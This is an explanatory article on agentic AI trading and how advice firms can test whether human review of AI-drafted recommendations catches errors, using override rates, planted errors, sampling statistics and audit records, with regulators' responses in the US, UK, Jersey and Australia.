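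Agentic trading is growing fast from a small base. The Information reports that Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, and that many used them for experiments or research. Finder's November figure was about 200,000 accounts, with $1.6 billion of trades in total. The US chief executive of Moomoo, another broker, told the Hindustan Times that agents could account for about 20% of trading volume by the end of the year.

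Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day by late September. These can hardly all be trades, because 30 million trades averaging just 53 dollars would have reached the 1.6 billion dollar total in a single day. The figure probably includes requests for prices and account balances.

Even a much smaller number of trades would be too many for most clients to review. Reviewing thirty a day at four minutes each would take two hours, and part of an agent's appeal is that it saves that time. A 19-year-old investor told the Hindustan Times that it was nice to "make money without having to lift a finger". His account had grown from 3,000 to 8,000 dollars in a few months, though reporters hear more often from investors who are making money. Someone who values that convenience has little reason to keep trade approvals turned on.

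The woman with the mortgage couldn't let a Robinhood agent trade in her retirement account, because Finder reports that agents don't have access to those accounts. But she could fund an agent's account with 60,000 dollars she had set aside to pay off the loan. Robinhood's terms make her responsible for the result. The company states that it doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents and that customers assume all the risk of their orders. Robinhood tells customers "You stay in control" on its product page, but warns further down that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

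Finder found that the other companies it compared also place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when a US broker fails, doesn't cover losses from bad trades either.

According to Roberts, Robinhood argues that hosting an agent isn't financial advice and compares an agent's suggestions to what a customer might hear from a friend or find on the internet. This is plausible if a customer tells the agent to buy $200 of Ford stock. If she asks for good investments and the agent picks them, in an app the broker designed and with a model from the broker's list, the argument is much less convincing, and her approval mainly protects the broker.

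### How regulators have responded

On 23 June 2026, a group of US House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to the SEC's chairman to ask for his views on trading by AI agents. Finder reports that they asked 13 questions, including when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and requested answers by 31 July. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports that they also asked whether existing law is enough or Congress needs to act. A blogger at elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, had found no public reply by 13 August.

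In October, the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands", according to Jarvis (2026), *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*. The same month, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, repeated its technology-neutral position and advised firms to keep humans in the loop where appropriate, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. These statements leave open whether a broker must supervise an agent that it lets a client use but claims not to control.

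The FCA answered part of that question for the UK in guidance on 24 November. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a company that offers an agent may need authorisation if the agent gives financial advice or makes payments, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Firms must also prepare for customers who send their own agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do.

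Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that the FCA wants firms to show they can manage an agent's risks "in real time and in stress situations". As the two publications describe it, the guidance focuses on controls and accountability and doesn't require a person to approve every action. A firm could probably meet it with limits and monitoring, as long as these worked when markets were falling.

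### Is case-by-case approval ending?

The case for ending individual approval of high-volume decisions starts with the number of reviewers it requires. A firm that can't afford 95 reviewers may hire six, who will look at each decision for fifteen seconds and give 10,000 approvals a day that look like a safeguard. Clients might be safer if the firm spent the same money on testing, tighter limits and a second system. Stock markets chose controls like these over individual approval years ago, and officials who value overall accountability more than human review of each decision are moving in the same direction.

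On the opposing view, a firm may delegate only as many decisions as its staff can review. If ten advisers can each properly review 42 recommendations a day, at ten minutes each, the firm's agents may issue 420 a day, and the firm must hire more advisers before the agents issue more. This limit also reduces the harm from an undiscovered fault, because an agent that can act 420 times a day harms fewer people before someone notices than one that can act 10,000 times. The view has some legal support, since under the ICO's draft guidance a significant decision that nobody reviewed counts as automated, however many such decisions the firm makes.

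Such a cap would make advice slower and more expensive, and people with small accounts would probably lose access first. Firms would also be tempted to classify more of their agents' work as immaterial. Still, the fact that firms can't review everything at this volume doesn't show that they need to delegate material decisions at this volume.

The two positions conflict less if people approve decisions instead of actions. One change to a client's portfolio may take an agent dozens of actions, such as reading her record, comparing funds and splitting the order. If 10,000 actions carry out 200 such changes, five advisers can give each change a ten-minute review and leave the individual actions to automatic limits. The adviser would see one proposal to raise the client's holding in shares from 40% to 80% of her portfolio, even if the agent planned to spread the trades over 40 days.

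Grouping doesn't help when every action is a new investment decision, as may happen when a client's agent looks for opportunities overnight. The client can't approve those trades while asleep, so she has to either limit how much the agent can lose or make it wait until morning.

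## How can a firm show that its human review works?

A firm that relies on an adviser's approval, whether for every draft or only for large changes to a portfolio, needs evidence that the approval catches errors. A policy that promises a human in the loop is weak evidence, because firms use the phrase for different arrangements. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial conduct, reviewed 624 uses of AI that 23 firms were using or developing in December 2023. *Beware the gap* (2024), ASIC's report on the review, found that most of the firms claimed a human in the loop for most of their models, but that person might make each decision, handle only the exceptions, help to train the model or test it from time to time.

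Published examples of better evidence are scarce. The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommends assessing whether overseers are effective, but its section on human oversight contains no case study. Research offers few examples either, because most of it is conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). A firm therefore has to measure its own reviewers' performance.

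### A low override rate has two explanations

The override rate, the share of drafts that advisers reject or change, is the easiest figure to collect. It shows that advisers can stop a draft and sometimes do. But a rate near zero could mean either that the tool is excellent or that advisers are not paying attention.

The table compares two invented firms. Advisers at both firms wrongly stop one in a thousand sound drafts. Advisers at the first firm catch 90% of defective drafts, while those at the second catch only 4%.

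| Per 1,000 drafts | Excellent tool, attentive advisers | Weak tool, inattentive advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 1 | 20 |
| Drafts stopped | about 2 | about 2 |
| Defective drafts approved | 0.1 on average | about 19 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 50 | 45 | 2 |

Both firms report an override rate of 0.2%, but the second sends clients almost 200 times as many defective letters. Only the last row, which comes from errors the firm planted, shows which advisers are reading the letters.

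The override rate is more useful when the firm knows roughly how often its tool is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual article about software security, suggests comparing the two. If pre-launch tests found defects in 2% of drafts and advisers stop only 0.2% of drafts, advisers are catching at most a tenth of the defective ones, even if every stop is correct.

The comparison is less reliable for one person. An adviser who reviews 200 drafts from the excellent tool has an 82% chance of seeing no defective ones, so having no overrides would not be a reason to discipline him.

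### Review times and second opinions

A short review time can prove that a review was inadequate, because nobody can read call notes in fifteen seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the review was adequate, since the adviser may have left the draft open while he took a phone call. Averages can also hide rushed work, because an adviser who spends 19 minutes on one draft and one minute on the next averages ten. The firm should count the reviews that were too short to include the necessary checks, and log whether the adviser opened the call notes before approving the draft.

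Agreement between reviewers shows whether they apply the same standard. Two advisers look at the same drafts separately, and neither sees the other's answer. The raw figure is misleading when nearly all drafts pass. Suppose each adviser stops 20 of the same 1,000 drafts, but they have only five stops in common. They agree on 970 drafts, or 97%, although two people who each stopped 20 at random would agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

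kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The advisers' level of agreement here is about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The firm would learn most by asking a third person to look at the 30 drafts on which the advisers disagreed.

High agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right, though. All three people who approved Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment agreed.

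### What happened to overridden and accepted cases

In the EU, banks already have to study the results of overrides if they use their own models to grade credit risk when calculating how much capital they need. They must document overrides and the staff responsible, then analyse how the affected loans performed, including separately for each person who overrode the model. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, quotes the rule on a question-and-answer page.

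An investment firm can calculate what a rejected portfolio would have earned, whereas a lender never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Suppose the adviser keeps the retirement client at 40% in shares, and bonds then stay level. If share prices rise by 20%, the rejected portfolio would have made her 16,000 dollars more. If share prices fall by 30%, his override saves her 24,000 dollars.

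Neither result shows whether he was right, because she needed 60,000 dollars in two years whatever the market did. A better test is whether she could pay off the mortgage without selling shares at a loss. Comparing overridden cases with accepted ones can also mislead the firm, because advisers tend to override drafts for unusual clients, whose results would have differed anyway. Outcomes are still worth collecting, but they arrive too late to show whether this month's reviews are working.

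### Planting errors on purpose

Airports have the same difficulty measuring attention, because real weapons in baggage are rare. Their X-ray machines can insert pictures of weapons into the images of real passengers' bags. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that the screener gets a message after finding or missing a planted picture, and after raising an alarm when the machine hasn't planted one. Airports typically add pictures to the images of 1% to 4% of passenger bags. The technique increases screeners' attention and motivation, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), but the pictures have to be realistic. Otherwise, screeners could learn to spot the edges of a pasted image instead of looking for weapons.

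An advice firm could make realistic seeded errors by withholding a fact from its tool. It would choose a client whose call notes mention a large planned withdrawal, remove the withdrawal from the data the tool receives, and let the tool write the client's letter. The letter would read as fluently as any other, and a reviewer could find the mistake only by reading the notes. Invented clients work less well, because advisers would notice that the client isn't theirs, but they are more useful at firms where a central team reviews drafts for people it has never met.

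Suppose, in an invented test, advisers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors. The detection rate is 70%, but 50 errors are a small sample. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

(c + z²/2n ± z × √(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here c is the share caught (0.7), n is the number of seeded errors (50) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 56% to 81%. The firm can conclude that its advisers catch more than half of such errors, but not that they meet a target of 75%. It would need about 320 seeded errors to narrow the margin to about five percentage points either way. If ten advisers share the 50 errors equally, each sees five. An adviser who catches three of the five has an interval from 23% to 88%, which is far too wide for ranking staff.

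The overall rate can also hide the result that matters most. Suppose 20 of the seeded errors were wrong figures, 15 were faults in reasoning and 15 were unsuitable recommendations, and advisers caught 19, 11 and 5 of them, respectively. The overall rate is still 70%, but advisers missed two-thirds of the unsuitable recommendations. The firm should report the rate for each type separately. It should also choose the mix of errors before the test, because it could raise the overall rate by planting more wrong figures.

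Advisers may also find seeded errors easier to catch than the tool's own. Ghanem proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors by its miss rate on errors from another source. If advisers missed 30% of the seeded errors but 60% of the tool's own known errors, the ratio would be 2, and the seeded test would overstate how well the review works. Withholding a fact from the tool so that it makes the mistake itself should bring the ratio closer to 1, though nobody seems to have tested this on advice letters.

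The firm also needs some drafts that an expert has already confirmed are sound, to measure how often advisers stop good work. With the detection rate d, the false-stop rate f and the override rate o, it can estimate the tool's defect rate:

defect rate = (o − f) ÷ (d − f)

If advisers stop 6.1% of drafts, catch 60% of defective drafts and wrongly stop 5% of sound ones, an estimated 2% of drafts are defective. But if they wrongly stop only 4% of sound drafts, the estimate rises to almost 4%, so the firm shouldn't rely on this calculation alone.

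According to Gaube and colleagues, effective oversight depends on the interventions available as well as on people's ability to identify errors. A full test would therefore track each error that reviewers catch until someone confirms that the system has cancelled the affected orders.

### Checking the letters that got through

A firm can use seeded errors to test its advisers, and it can check the letters clients receive by taking a random sample of those the advisers approved. In another invented example, an experienced checker examines 300 randomly chosen approved letters and finds no defects.

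If the checker finds no defects in 300 accepted letters drawn at random, the firm can be about 95% confident that the defect rate is below 1%. If 1% of accepted letters were defective, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this upper limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. A limit of 1% still allows up to 100 defective letters among 10,000. If the checker had found one defect, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

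The 1% limit holds only if the checker recognises every defect. If she catches only 70% of them, the limit rises to about 1.4%. If she works from the same incomplete records as the tool, she can't detect mortgages missing from those records, however many letters she reads. If AI agents wrote the letters, she would also need to see their intermediate steps, because reviewing the output alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues.

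A clean sample also can't show that the advisers contributed anything, because an excellent tool would produce the same result without them. The firm could learn more by recording when people find each defect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this for AI-generated research work, with separate categories for defects found during review, after review but before the output is used, and later. For an adviser, these stages would be during the review, after the review but before the orders go out, and after the trade.

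Suppose reviewers catch 12 defects and the firm later discovers 3 that they missed. The detection rate appears to be 80%, but if another 5 defects are never discovered, the true rate is 60%. A firm that investigates more thoroughly will find more of those 5, so its measured rate may fall even though its reviewers perform as well as before.

### A review procedure for the retirement account

The measurements are of little use if the review procedure gives the adviser no fair chance of catching the error. The procedure below keeps the ten minutes of the earlier review but changes the order of the steps. It adds two minutes for writing and a way to refer the case to a senior colleague. Costs assume $2 a minute for the adviser and $4 a minute for the colleague.

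| Step | Average cost per draft | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Read the call notes and source data | 8 minutes, 16 dollars | Lenders with private information improved on a model's recommendations in a field experiment. |
| Write down a suitable range before opening the draft | 1 minute, 2 dollars | Research on anchoring supports it, but people may then resist good advice. |
| Read the draft and compare it with the range | 2 minutes, 4 dollars | The comparison makes a large difference visible. |
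| Give a reason for approving or rejecting | 1 minute, 2 dollars | Having to explain a decision can improve attention or discourage overrides. |
| Escalate doubtful cases without penalty | 1.80 dollars, if 3% of drafts take 15 minutes of the colleague's time | Staff at AXA Rosenberg knew of an error but had no effective route past its chief designer. |
| Cap the caseload | Extra staff when drafts exceed the cap | Airports limit screening time, but no one has established the right cap for advice. |

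For the retirement client, the adviser reads the note about the mortgage, writes "30% to 50% in shares, needs 60,000 dollars in two years", and only then opens a draft that recommends 80% in shares. He doesn't have to remember the phone call, because he has just read the note.

Writing a range is a compromise between speed and a full independent check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on workshops in which people asked to oversee an AI that marked students' tests mostly wanted to mark every test themselves and compare the grades. An adviser who built a complete portfolio for each client before looking at the draft would lose much of the time the tool saves. A range takes a minute to write and is precise enough to catch a recommendation as far out as 80%.

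The adviser gives a reason for approvals as well because otherwise the easier decision, which in an advice queue is usually approval, gets less thought. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes this imbalance in recruitment, where a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's answers but reject another with one click because of a low automated score.

If the adviser is unsure, he can pass the draft to a senior colleague with the power to hold the orders. The firm shouldn't count escalations against his output or require him to prove an error before he escalates. If the colleague sent every case back with "use your judgement", the adviser would soon stop asking.

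At 12 minutes a draft, an adviser can review 35 drafts in a seven-hour day, so the adviser with forty would need eight hours or some help. Even 35 may be too many if attention fades. According to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), EU aviation rules say that cabin baggage screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. The same schedule would leave the adviser time for 23 drafts a day. Reading letters isn't the same as searching images, so the aviation limit is a precedent for having a cap but not a guide to its size. Screeners switch to another position during the break, and an adviser could use the time to ring clients.

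The full procedure costs about 26 dollars a draft, compared with 20 for the earlier review, which adds 5,800 dollars for 1,000 drafts. If 20 of those drafts are defective and each catch saves a client 5,000 dollars, the extra steps must raise the detection rate from 60% to about 66% to cover their cost. A firm can test whether they do by putting drafts with planted errors through both versions of the review.

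### Records that let an examiner reconstruct the decision

An examiner who looks at the case two years later needs to know what the adviser could see at the time. Jersey FSC's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026), which creates no new requirements, distinguishes auditability from explainability. Auditability means being able to show how an AI-assisted outcome came about, including the inputs, system version, output, and any human review or override. Explainability means understanding why the system reached its result. A firm can keep a complete audit trail even for a model it can't fully explain.

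| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Client data as they stood that day, with the call notes | Did the firm know about the mortgage, and did the tool receive that information? |
| Model version, settings and instructions | Was this the version that the firm had tested? |
| The draft exactly as the adviser saw it | What was he approving? |
| His range, with the time he wrote it | Did he form a view before opening the draft? |
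| The documents he opened, and for how long | Could he have noticed the problem? |
| His decision, reason and any escalation | What did he consider, and who else knew? |
| The orders and any later correction | Did his decision take effect? |

A firm needs to keep a dated copy of the client data the AI tool used, because the live record will change. If someone adds a client's mortgage to the record after she complains, an examiner who sees only the current record might conclude that the tool ignored it.

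The written reason can mislead too. Forty approvals that all give the reason "reviewed and suitable" are little better evidence of review than forty clicks. If the adviser lets an AI tool write the reason, the entry doesn't show what he thought. The firm can check a few approvals to see whether each reason mentions something specific to the client that isn't in the letter.

In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit that isn't specific to finance, the ICO asks organisations to log overrides with reasons and document how they sample and test decisions. A log of overrides alone would not show the mistake with the retirement account, because that mistake was an approval.

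An examiner also needs to know which AI systems the firm has. Jersey FSC recommends a register that lists each important use of AI, the type of AI, its main data inputs, its risk rating and who is responsible for oversight. ASIC found that firms don't always keep such records up to date. One firm required all its models to be in a register, then discovered while answering ASIC's questions that some were missing.

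Another Australian firm used a model to score the risk that borrowers would default. About ten months after launch, an internal report described incomplete documentation, poor governance and a "black box" whose variables nobody could explain. The firm kept using the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. A person reviewing the firm's credit decisions could have recorded the score but not the reasons for it.

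These findings predate much of the recent growth in generative AI, and Australian regulators have since written to firms again. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, now expects human involvement in high-risk decisions and an inventory of AI uses, according to Corrs' *AI governance ASIC and APRA letters to industry on emerging AI risks*.

Evidence that human review works can affect how much control a tool needs. On Jersey's scale, a use of AI that directly affects customers can be rated medium if it has meaningful human review. A firm that claims this rating for its advice tool should be able to produce its reviewers' detection rate. If the review is a formality, the tool belongs in the highest category, with senior approval and independent validation.

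### Could a seeded error reach a client?

The most serious objection to seeded errors is that an adviser might approve one and the firm might then act on it. The test is meant to reveal missed errors, so the firm has to assume that the adviser will miss many of them.

A firm can attach a hidden tag to each test draft, so that clicking "approve" shows the adviser a message instead of sending the letter. As a second barrier, the draft can use a copy of the client's account with a number that the trading system rejects. If advisers miss 15 seeded errors a year and the tag fails once in a thousand times, an error would get past the tag about once in 67 years. That figure assumes that tags fail independently, but a faulty software update could disable them all at once, so the second barrier matters. Someone outside the advice team should also confirm at the end of each day that the firm has retrieved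 every test draft.

A technical block can't stop an adviser from calling a real client about a false recommendation before he clicks anything. The firm can reduce this risk by choosing errors that advisers can detect from the notes alone, and by telling advisers that tests happen, though not when. Where even a small risk is unacceptable, it can use closed cases in a separate test session. This is less realistic, because people who know they are taking a test tend to be more careful.

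The tests also take up advisers' time. At 12 minutes each, 50 seeded errors take ten hours a year, which costs 1,200 dollars. Seeding errors at an airport's rate, say in 2% of 10,000 drafts, would cost 4,800 dollars, plus the work of preparing the errors.

The ICO suggests a harsher version called mystery shopping, in which the organisation gives misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. For example, an adviser who rejected the 80% recommendation might see a false message that the client had no need for cash. If he backed down without checking his notes, the firm would learn that his overrides are easy to reverse. The exercise could teach staff to distrust accurate information if used often, so it suits an occasional audit better than daily work.

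### When the measure becomes a target

Each measure is easy to game. An adviser with a target for overrides can meet it by correcting spelling, and one with a minimum review time can leave drafts open without reading them. If his bonus depends on catching seeded errors, he can reject nearly everything. Suppose he catches 48 of 50 seeded errors but stops 40 of 100 sound drafts, while a colleague catches 35 errors and stops five sound drafts. He scores higher on errors caught, but the firm would probably prefer the colleague's work once it also counted the sound drafts each had stopped. Advisers can also warn one another about test drafts. Ghanem recommends keeping the test material confidential and changing it regularly.

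Firms could avoid some of this by using the results to fix the process before using them to judge people. If advisers miss two-thirds of the unsuitable recommendations, the most likely causes are a crowded queue or hard-to-find call notes, which a bonus would not fix.

Managers also have reasons to game the tests. The head of advice may have to show a regulator that she took reasonable steps, and a 95% detection rate on obvious errors would look like proof. Internal auditors or model validators should therefore choose the seeded errors, agree the pass mark before the test and report the result to the board. A regulator should ask to see the errors as well as the score, because a misspelt client name and an overlooked mortgage count equally towards it.
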